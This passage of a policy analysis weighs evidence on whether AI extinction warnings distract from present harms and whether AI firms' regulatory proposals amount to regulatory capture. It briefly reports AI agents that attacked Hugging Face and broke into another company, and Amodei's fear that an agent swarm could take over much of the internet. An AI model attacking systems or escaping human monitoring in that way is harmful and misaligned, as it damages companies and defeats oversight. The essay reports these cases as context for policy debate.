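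The distraction hypothesis can mean that ordinary people come to care less about present harms, that journalists cover them less, or that lawmakers and funders spend less time and money on them. Researchers can test the claim about ordinary people with an experiment in which they decide who sees a warning. To test the claim about journalists, they have to count articles over several years, and for lawmakers and funders they need records of hearings, bills and grants. The answers could differ, since voters might stay just as worried about facial recognition while the committee that could restrict it spends the year on superintelligence.

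### What alarming headlines do to readers

The best evidence on ordinary people comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All 10,800 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice. The researchers balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

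Participants in three of the four groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about threats to human existence, another about immediate harms, and another about AI's benefits, while the fourth read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then judged existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they rated whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how much impact it would have.

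The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If such headlines also distract people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed. The adjusted p-value accounts for the 69 hypotheses tested across the three studies, and a low value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a result.

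| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

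Only one of the seven estimates is negative, the direction the distraction hypothesis predicts. It is also the largest in size of those measured on ten-point scales and narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, so a critic could reasonably take it seriously. But when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question in the third study with a bigger sample, the drop did not reappear. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points out of ten.

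The third study found no statistically significant fall, but it could have missed a real one. The 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the published p-values, go no lower than about −0.2 on its three ten-point scales. A large distraction effect from these headlines is therefore unlikely, though a very small one remains possible.

The positive numbers suggest that fear of one danger may add to fear of others. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues for this view. It is plausible because someone who hears that AI could escape control may also trust it less to choose job applicants. But only the first positive result is statistically convincing, and a critic could attribute it to the headlines making AI seem able to do anything, good or bad. Serazio thinks the warnings work as advertising in this way.

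In the second study, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how powerful they thought AI was, but they don't report the answers in the main article. They did not measure trust in AI companies. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a warning makes the company that issues it look more honest, or its products more impressive.

Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could give every danger a ten, whereas people with limited time have to choose which cause to support. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank the outcomes and invited some to sign a petition for responsible AI development, which would be closer to a real choice, but the main article leaves out those results too. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with months of news, and nobody in 2024 had yet read about AI agents breaking into another company.

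In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. The experiment can support about that much, but the blog post goes further and says the distraction claim "simply is not true". The post does make a fair point about bias. Hoes announced the result on social media by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom", so she is unlikely to have been trying to please people who fear extinction.

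### An audience at Harvard

A talk exposes people to extinction warnings for longer than five headlines do. The Harvard event mentioned earlier was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. About 180 people attended on 11 March 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. He then talked for about 35 minutes with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

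Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after and could match the answers of 89 people. These respondents' average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them. Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

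This is weak evidence even of the talk's own effect. The audience was self-selected, about half didn't complete both surveys, and there was no comparison group. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own speech. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* acknowledges that people who had just listened to him may have felt some pressure to agree.

The survey's biggest weakness as a test of the distraction hypothesis is that it had no questions about bias, deepfakes or jobs. One question was whether the risk of extinction should be a global priority, and agreement rose from 93 to 96 percent. A similar question about present harms would have shown whether people worried less about them after an hour on extinction.

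### What the public worries about

Many people outside that lecture hall also say extinction matters. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70 percent of American voters agreed with the May 2023 extinction statement, and a 2024 survey in which about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did. But it is easy to agree with a statement in a poll, and people who do may worry more about other things. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, conclude from earlier research that most people worry more about concrete problems such as losing their jobs. Hoes and Gilardi's participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

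Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that extinction mobilises the public less than threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see how extinction scenarios involve them. They work for organisations that want the public to engage with AI policy, so they had a reason to look for an effective message, but no obvious reason to prefer one fear to another.

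If they are right, talk of extinction is poorly suited to distracting the public from present harms. It may still set back people who want AI regulated. A campaigner who uses their only television interview to talk about extinction will probably win fewer supporters than one who talks about jobs. They also miss a chance to discuss present harms, even though viewers still care about them.

Fear of AI also tends to go with support for regulating it. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents compared pairs of invented proposals for governing AI at work, in policing and in war. They chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than ones that put innovation first, and the preference was strongest among those who saw AI as risky. Many of the present harms occur in work and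 policing, so people who fear AI seem to want more protection there too. But a cautious person may both fear AI and like rules, without either attitude causing the other.

An AI executive's warning might reduce support for regulation, without reducing anyone's concern about bias, if it makes the company seem responsible. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used a 2023 American survey and found that people who saw more risk were more willing to slow down or ban advanced AI, while people who trusted AI companies were less willing. These findings are correlations, so testing the effect of warnings would require an experiment that varies who gives the warning and then measures trust.

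All of these surveys came before the alarm of September 2026. People may since have moved extinction higher up their list of worries.

### Counting news stories

Journalists wrote much less about extinction than critics' complaints might suggest. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles that mentioned harms or risks from AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The table gives the share that raised each kind of concern. An article could raise more than one.

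| Concern | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Economic harm, including lost jobs | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation | 18.5% |
| Privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Existential risk | 7.2% |
| Environmental harm | 1.9% |

About three and a half times as many articles raised economic harm as raised existential risk, and nearly twice as many raised discrimination or bias. The researchers count copyright under legal risks, a wider category that appeared in about a third of the articles.

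These figures are approximate. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to sort the articles, and when they checked it against 1,060 human judgements, it had put about 15 percent of cases in an irrelevant category. They also couldn't read most paywalled articles, so the sample leaves out much of the reporting that politicians and executives read.

Extinction may have seemed to dominate news coverage of AI risk more than it did because the stories about it were so frightening. *10 Graphs about Sentiments in AI News Coverage*, a personal data page, reports that ethical issues, job losses and misuse were the most common topics in headlines about AI risk, but that advanced AI accounted for the largest share of the headlines that induced fear.

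The researchers also analysed the whole period together, so their figures can't show whether coverage of extinction displaced coverage of other topics. Even monthly counts would be hard to interpret, because total AI coverage rose so sharply. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) concludes that after November 2022 almost any topic connected with AI got more coverage than before, and that the tone became more cautious and sometimes alarmist.

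Suppose, with invented numbers, that newspapers would have published 1,000 articles about AI in a year without any extinction warnings, 300 of them about present harms. The warnings prompt another 400 articles, of which 40 also discuss present harms. The share of articles about present harms falls from 30 to 24 percent, but the number rises from 300 to 340. Critics could cite the falling share as evidence of distraction, while defenders could cite the rising number as evidence against it. The defenders have the better argument here, but only because the example specifies how many articles there would have been without the warnings, which nobody knows in reality.

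Comparing news outlets gives a hint about whether coverage of extinction displaces coverage of present harms. Right-leaning outlets in the 27-country sample mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 percent of articles against 6.8). *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a related study of six countries, reports separate figures for American outlets. Right-leaning ones also wrote more about discrimination and toxic content (36.1 percent against 24.9), but less about social, economic and environmental harm (25.7 percent against 36.7). This mixed pattern suggests that attention to extinction doesn't simply reduce attention to other harms. Politics explains the pattern better, since much of the discrimination that right-leaning outlets worried about was bias against conservatives.

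Some critics also charge that rich countries' fear of extinction hides harm to poorer ones. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that online misinformation is already doing damage in Kenya, among other places. In the 27-country sample, African articles mentioned existential risk less often than those from any other region, and mentioned harms to society, which include misinformation and lost jobs, more often. This suggests that newspapers in poorer countries don't simply copy Silicon Valley's worries. But the charge is mainly about where rich countries put their money and attention, which African news coverage doesn't measure.

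Positive coverage of AI's economics may take more news space from present harms than extinction warnings do. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, which found that most of the research describes coverage of AI as largely positive and focused on economics. An editor who wants more stories about wrongful arrests could make room by cutting stories about product launches before those about extinction.

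### The argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument formally, drawing on versions from *Nature*, the philosopher David Thorstad and others. They claim only to reconstruct a common line of thought, and don't attribute the whole of it to any one critic. One premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
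- technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation;
- AI companies frame the discussion around future risks;
- political leaders concentrate on laws about future AI.

The other premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does now. The conclusion follows from the two premises, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both.

For each effect, they ask whether it has happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But they think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. Its success made investors expect profits and made researchers fear that progress was faster than they had thought. Worry and investment would then rise together even if neither affected the other.

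This is a good objection to inferring the effect from the timing. But the warnings could still have attracted a little money, even if ChatGPT attracted most of it. More investment also wouldn't necessarily distract from present harms, since some of the money could pay for work on them.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that AI executives are prominent in policy discussions, but point out that executives in many other industries have been too, usually while playing down risks. They see little evidence that AI companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. In 2024, whistleblowers complained that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety. Such agreements would be odd if the company wanted everyone to talk about danger, but less odd if it wanted to control who did. To show that lawmakers still act on present harms, Swoboda and colleagues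 cite bills against deepfakes that California's governor signed in 2024, the same year he vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks.

The other premise holds only if more attention to one subject leaves less for another. They argue that this often isn't the case, and that someone investigating how AI could cause a catastrophe may also find its smaller harms. But they concede that some choices conflict. For example, a developer might remove biased and abusive text from its training data to reduce present harms, while someone worried about extinction might consider that work useless.

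Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. That conclusion is fair, but it doesn't show that the argument is false. For much of the argument, they offer an alternative explanation that is at least as plausible, without testing the two against each other. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

### Research money

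Some of the best-known organisations that work on present harms received larger grants after the spring of 2023, which suggests that funders did not abandon present harms for extinction risk. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years. The League's 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount nearly quadrupled. The foundation also gave the Distributed AI Research Institute $1.1 million over two years, after $1 million over three years in 2021. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms, although they set no timetable.

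These grants rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but little else. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have begun before the extinction statement. The organisations might have received more if extinction hadn't been in the news. Or the warnings may have helped them, by persuading donors that AI mattered and prompting some to support the other side of the argument.

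A proper comparison would need yearly totals for both kinds of research from governments, companies and foundations, and a rule for classifying work that serves both purposes. For example, a method for finding out why a model gave a particular answer could expose racial bias in a lending system or hidden aims in a much more powerful system, so a funder could list it under either heading.

### Who gets a hearing

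Critics can accept everything Hoes and Gilardi found and still believe that extinction warnings distract from present harms. Participants in an online survey don't decide whom a committee invites to testify or what a legislature leaves undone, so an experiment on them can't show whether the warnings affect those decisions. *Nature*'s editorial raised a similar institutional concern, that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and shuts out other people.

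Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives have access because of their money and existing power, and that academics and civil society groups also signed the extinction statement. Money and power explain that access, but not what executives use it to talk about.

Some lawmakers have tried not to be distracted by extinction warnings. Britain's House of Lords said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, including cyber attacks and child abuse material. The warning suggests that members thought distraction was a real possibility.

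Distraction is harder to detect in a legislature, because a bill that nobody drafts leaves no record. Congress might have passed no law on facial recognition even without extinction warnings, since it fails to legislate on many subjects. But if the warnings do crowd out attention to present harms, they are more likely to do so in a legislature than among the public. A committee has limited time for hearings, while people can worry about two things at once and a website can always publish another article.

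## Would the rules that AI companies ask for protect them from competitors?

AI executives have asked for regulation of their own industry at hearings. Critics call this an attempt at regulatory capture. They think the companies want safety rules that only rich firms can afford to follow, and that warnings of catastrophe help to get such rules passed. This charge is easier to check than most of the others, because a law specifies who must obey it and companies leave a record of which laws they supported and opposed.

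### Why a company might want regulation

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A government can keep out new competitors or hold back substitute products, which no company can do by itself. The few firms that benefit know what they are getting, but the cost is spread across so many customers that they hardly notice it. If a rule earns one company $100 million and costs 100 million people $2 each, the public loses twice what the company gains, but no one loses enough to justify hiring a lobbyist. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier.

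A company can even profit from a rule that costs it money, if the rule costs its rivals more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this raising rivals' costs in a 1983 paper. Weaker rivals let the company charge higher prices. If its sales volume stays the same, it gains whenever

*revenue* × *price rise* > *its own added cost*.

A company with $10 billion in revenue that spends $10 million on compliance comes out ahead if it can raise its prices by just over 0.1 percent.

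Companies seldom ask for protection openly. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described in 1983 how moral and commercial interests can support the same rule. In his example, Baptists wanted the law to close liquor shops on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers wanted it because they could then sell illegal liquor without competition from the shops. The Baptists' moral argument gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law.

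Yandle's story explains who supports a rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad. Sunday closing may reduce drunkenness even if it makes bootleggers rich. The story also suggests a test of motives. Bootleggers want the shops closed, but they don't want more police looking for illegal liquor. Similarly, a company that only wants protection from competitors would probably support the parts of a safety law that burden other firms and resist the parts that restrict its own conduct.

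A company that asks for rules should also care about who pays for them. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, an essay hostile to AI regulation, says that the big Chicago meatpackers supported federal meat inspection in 1906 because they already had inspectors and needed them to export to Europe. They fought only over who would pay for the inspections, and got the Treasury to pay.

Capture can also mean that no rule passes. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy specialists about how the industry influences government. The specialists mainly feared that this influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals over others. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting and 13 mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying. The interviews don't measure how much influence companies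 have, but they suggest that looking for capture only in strict laws would miss the kind that specialists fear most.

### What a compliance cost does to a small company

Critics of AI safety laws rely mostly on the fact that some compliance costs are fixed. A company needs roughly the same lawyers and reports whether it has a thousand customers or a million. The table shows a yearly compliance cost of $10 million as a share of revenue, first under a law that covers every company and then under one that covers only companies with at least $500 million in revenue.

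| Company's yearly revenue | Law covers everyone | Law starts at $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $20 million | 50% | 0% |

The law that covers every company would probably destroy the smallest one. With the exemption, the smallest company pays nothing and the largest still pays $10 million, which gives the smallest a slight advantage. The largest company also can't raise prices to recover the money, because the rule hasn't weakened its small competitors.

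An exemption doesn't help a company that grows past the limit. A company with $500 million of revenue would spend 2 percent of it, or $10 million, on compliance, which is a burden but unlikely to stop a promising business from growing. If compliance cost $200 million instead, it would take 40 percent of that company's revenue and 2 percent of the largest company's. Whether a safety law protects established developers depends mainly on the threshold at which it applies and how much compliance costs companies just above it.

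### What the companies asked for and what they did

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. Licensing is the sort of control on entry that Stigler described. Altman also said he didn't want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects.

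OpenAI was less keen on a law that was close to passing. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in June 2023 that the company had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI had argued in a 2022 paper sent to European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, a label that would have brought strict duties. Altman also said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply, but withdrew the remark within days. Someone could honestly believe both that GPT-3 was harmless and that future models would need a licence, but the European law would have cost OpenAI money, while proposing a new agency cost it nothing.

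American states then wrote the laws that Congress didn't. Most of these laws measure a model's size by the amount of computing used to train it. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic step, and 10²⁶ FLOP means a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

| Law | Where it starts | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in training costs | Cautious support after amendments | Opposed |
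| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP, with the main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Endorsed before passage | Did not endorse |
| New York RAISE Act (signed 2025, later amended) | 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Supported | Supported once it was signed |

SB 1047, the strictest of these proposals, would have required developers to plan for shutting down a dangerous model and let California's attorney general sue those that didn't comply. It would have applied to models starting at $100 million in training costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, even if it would have protected them from start-ups. Their opposition is good evidence against the idea that large companies generally see safety laws as a way to keep competitors out.

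Anthropic's part in SB 1047 fits a different kind of capture. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that Senator Scott Wiener revised the bill to appease technology companies, partly on Anthropic's advice, and removed a government oversight body. Dario Amodei wrote to the governor only after these changes, listing the bill's advantages and drawbacks. Anthropic may have been right that the new body would have worked badly, but it used its influence to weaken a rule, as the specialists in the study by Wei and colleagues feared.

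SB 53 and the RAISE Act require much less, mostly that large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Before SB 53 passed, OpenAI asked California's governor to treat companies as compliant if they had already made similar commitments to federal or European authorities. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic also backed SB 315, an Illinois transparency bill. OpenAI's public position later moved towards Anthropic's. According to Malone News, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four pending California bills on 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned.

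Political spending is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's new position. Leading the Future, a group that campaigned against the main sponsor of the RAISE Act, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as a private person and whose company may disagree with him. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Most of the early money came from people who wanted lighter rules, but both figures date from before the main campaign for the November midterm elections, so they don't show who had spent more by polling day.

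### Amodei's plan

Amodei's requests grew more demanding during 2026. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that transparency was no longer enough, because Mythos had shown that frontier models posed real risks to banks, infrastructure and national security. He wanted outside experts to test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw any model that failed. Developers would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days.

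In September, Amodei (2026) asked for slower progress as well. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons for the change. AI had begun to speed up its own development around the summer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He argued that an extra year or two would now be very useful.

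The September plan had three steps. Developers would let outside evaluators work inside their offices with the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that some agreements between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He also said that Anthropic's support for regulation had already led people to accuse it of regulatory capture.

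His second essay, published on 30 November, turned the plan into five principles for a law, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises:

- Developers assess the risks of an advanced model before they train it or use it internally.
- Independent testers examine it, and the government can block it.
- Evaluators work inside every frontier developer.
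- Developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before they use a powerful new model to build its successor.
- Developers meet safety requirements before they move on to more capable models.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows a nuclear reaction. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for safety work. The evaluators could be government employees or private organisations with a government licence.

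According to Mowshowitz, he also said that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted cheap regulation would normally ask for the opposite on both points, because one national rule costs less to follow than fifty state rules and protection from lawsuits can save it a lot of money.

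### Altman and Brockman's memo

Altman and Brockman published a much shorter proposal on the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Its first principle is that there should be limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, which can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before they pass each new threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI thinks the main question should be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

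OpenAI suggests measuring intelligence partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the pieces of text that actually come next the probabilities *p₁*, *p₂*, … *p_N*, then

*perplexity* = exp(−(ln *p₁* + ln *p₂* + … + ln *p_N*) / *N*).

Lower perplexity is better. A perfect predictor would score 1, and a model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one quarter scores 4. The measure is objective and takes little compute, but raw scores are hard to compare because developers split text into pieces in different ways, and a model that has memorised the test text will score better than it should. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at hacking or programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. This may be why OpenAI wants to use other tests alongside perplexity.

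The memo sets no threshold and names no enforcer, and Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it has no penalty either. Altman asked for a government agency in 2023, but the memo doesn't. He called the proposal "a high-level idea" in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. A proposal this vague can't yet protect OpenAI from competitors or restrain OpenAI itself.

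### David Sacks's charge

The best-known critic of these requests is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as President Trump's AI adviser and now chairs his council of science and technology advisers. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was damaging start-ups. In May 2025, according to Freedom Bunker, he had said that superintelligence and mass unemployment were legitimate worries but that Anthropic exaggerated them because it had an agenda.

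By August 2026 he was attacking a proposal for an industry body to test models before release, which he attributed to Amodei and Demis Hassabis. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences. He expected waiting for tests to slow American companies down while China caught up.

On 13 September, Sacks replied to Amodei's first essay by telling Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post, in which he said that their two companies have a duopoly in frontier AI and so don't need anyone's permission. If they insisted on their preferred regulation first, he would conclude that they wanted regulatory capture. He added that they had good commercial reasons to be careful anyway, since customers dislike unpredictable software and a serious cyberattack could expose the companies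 to enormous lawsuits.

The reply to this depends on how close the competition is, since a company with no close rivals can slow down whenever it likes. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and claimed that the last ranked first on an index of coding agents. If that is right, Google is competing with Anthropic and OpenAI at the frontier, and either of them could lose its position by slowing down alone. Anthropic nevertheless did some of what Sacks suggested when it delayed its next model by six weeks.

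The columnist in Townhall makes the fixed-cost argument more directly than Sacks does, writing that a large company can easily absorb the cost of audits and a start-up cannot. Legal liability, he argues, grows with the harm a product does. He complains that Amodei left liability, which would cost Anthropic money, out of his September essay. The November essay answers that complaint, because Amodei asked there for regulation on top of existing liability. Liability also deters small companies less than large ones, because a start-up with $20 million can't pay for $1 billion of damage.

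The columnist names Meta as the competitor with the most to lose, because its open models compete with Anthropic's closed ones. He reports that Meta made more than $60 billion in profit the previous year. Meta could easily pay for audits, so fixed costs can't be the reason such a law would hurt it. A power to withdraw dangerous models could hurt Meta, because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

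Anthropic usually replies that it has supported exemptions for small developers, and has also pointed out that start-ups are among its most important customers. This reply is good for companies that build products on Claude but weaker for a start-up that wants to replace Claude, because Anthropic has less reason to protect such a start-up.

### The argument over 10²⁵

In a December 2026 post that Hot Air quotes, Sacks said that Anthropic's lobbyists were contradicting its chief executive, Amodei, who had written that the regulation Anthropic supported applied "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Sacks said the sample legislation that Anthropic had circulated in Congress defined a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. He put today's leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times as much, and noted that the California and New York laws start at 10²⁶.

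A law that used 10²⁵ FLOP as its only test would cover many companies that are far from the frontier, and Sacks would be right to complain about it. A widely used AI chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for about $2 an hour. At those rates, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, which plenty of start-ups could raise. By comparison, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million and 10²⁷ about $1.4 billion.

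But the framework that Anthropic published in June would apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development, according to Quartz. A start-up with a $14 million model would meet neither condition. The passage Sacks published mentions only the computing threshold. His complaint largely fails if the sample legislation kept the financial test, but if Anthropic's lobbyists dropped it, Amodei's description of the company's position was badly misleading.

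The financial test does cover one kind of newcomer, a company with rich backers that spends over $1 billion on research before it has sold anything. Such companies are also the most likely to catch up with Anthropic. It would be hard to exempt them from a safety law, since a new company's model can be as dangerous as an old one's. But the capture theory is strongest for these companies, because they would pay for compliance out of investors' money while Anthropic pays out of revenue.

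Lawmakers can also change a threshold after a law passes. Cheaper computing brings more companies over a fixed limit every year, and LawAI, a legal research group, argues that specific values will need updating as the technology advances. Anthropic proposed reviewing thresholds at least once a year and eventually basing them on what models can do. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*, critics of a bill in Congress objected that a regulator could change the very high thresholds in its licensing scheme. A future agency could lower a limit under pressure from large companies or raise it under pressure from small ones.

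### Safety reports and evaluators

Safety reporting requirements are the least likely of these rules to keep competitors out, because frontier developers already write such reports and small companies are exempt. The bigger danger is that the requirements achieve little. Mowshowitz thinks a company could satisfy a reporting law without taking it seriously, and notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept another as its real policy.

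Evaluators inside the company could cost far more. Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to the opinion piece *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* in The American Conservative. That would be $200 million a year, or about 0.6 percent of Anthropic's revenue at the rate of early 2026. A company with $500 million in revenue would pay 40 percent of its revenue for the same service, though it would presumably need fewer evaluators. A law that required something on this scale from every company above the limit would seriously discourage growth. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by charging each developer in proportion to its size, which is how the main federal regulator of national banks charges them for supervision.

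The choice of evaluator also matters. Sacks says that METR, which Amodei named as a suitable evaluator, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative points to funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, though METR says it takes no money from AI companies. These ties are a good reason not to let METR be the only judge of Anthropic's competitors, but they don't show that METR is lenient with Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic's report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating, which suggests that it isn't lenient. Having the government employ the evaluators would solve most of the problem, if it could find enough people who understand the work.

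### The power to block a model

Requiring approval before release would hurt newcomers more than requiring reports does. Suppose a review takes three months. An established developer can keep selling its previous model while it waits. A new company that spends $30 million a month and has nothing to sell loses $90 million. Even if the review is free, the delay favours the company that already has customers. The exemption for small developers doesn't help, because the newcomer needs approval just when it becomes a serious competitor.

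However, the same power could badly damage the companies asking for it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic switched off two models because of government restrictions, as described earlier. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. These events give the companies little reason to expect to control their regulator, and it is hard to see why a company that only wanted protection would ask the same government for more power over its products.

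Anthropic might do so because it prefers written rules to unwritten ones. Officials restricted those models under few published rules, and Amodei's law would make officials follow a set procedure. The Cato Institute generally opposes heavy regulation, but its *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* praises Anthropic's draft bill for defining a catastrophic risk in numbers, as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion of property damage. This definition would protect Anthropic and its competitors equally from an unfriendly official.

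### The waiting period

The waiting period would most slow the company that gets the most help from its own AI. Suppose one developer needs six months to build each new model with the help of its latest one, while a rival without such help needs nine. If the first developer has to wait three months before using its latest model, and works at the rival's pace until then, it finishes a third of the job during the wait and needs another four months for the rest. Its advantage shrinks from three months per model to two. The advantage would shrink less if the developer could use an older model during the wait.

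Anthropic says that Claude already leads a quarter of its research, so a waiting period should hurt it more than most developers. Some critics believe that Anthropic is falling behind and wants the law to slow Google down. They could be right if Google is now automating its research faster than Anthropic is. The effect would also depend on how the rule defines "frontier". If it means the best model in the industry, only the leader has to wait and everyone else can catch up, but if it means each developer's own best model, all of them wait.

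Investors didn't react as if the plan would hurt the company. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, to $98.85. But the shares had been below $83 the week before, so they were already moving a lot, and investors may have thought Congress would never pass the law.

### An agreement to slow down

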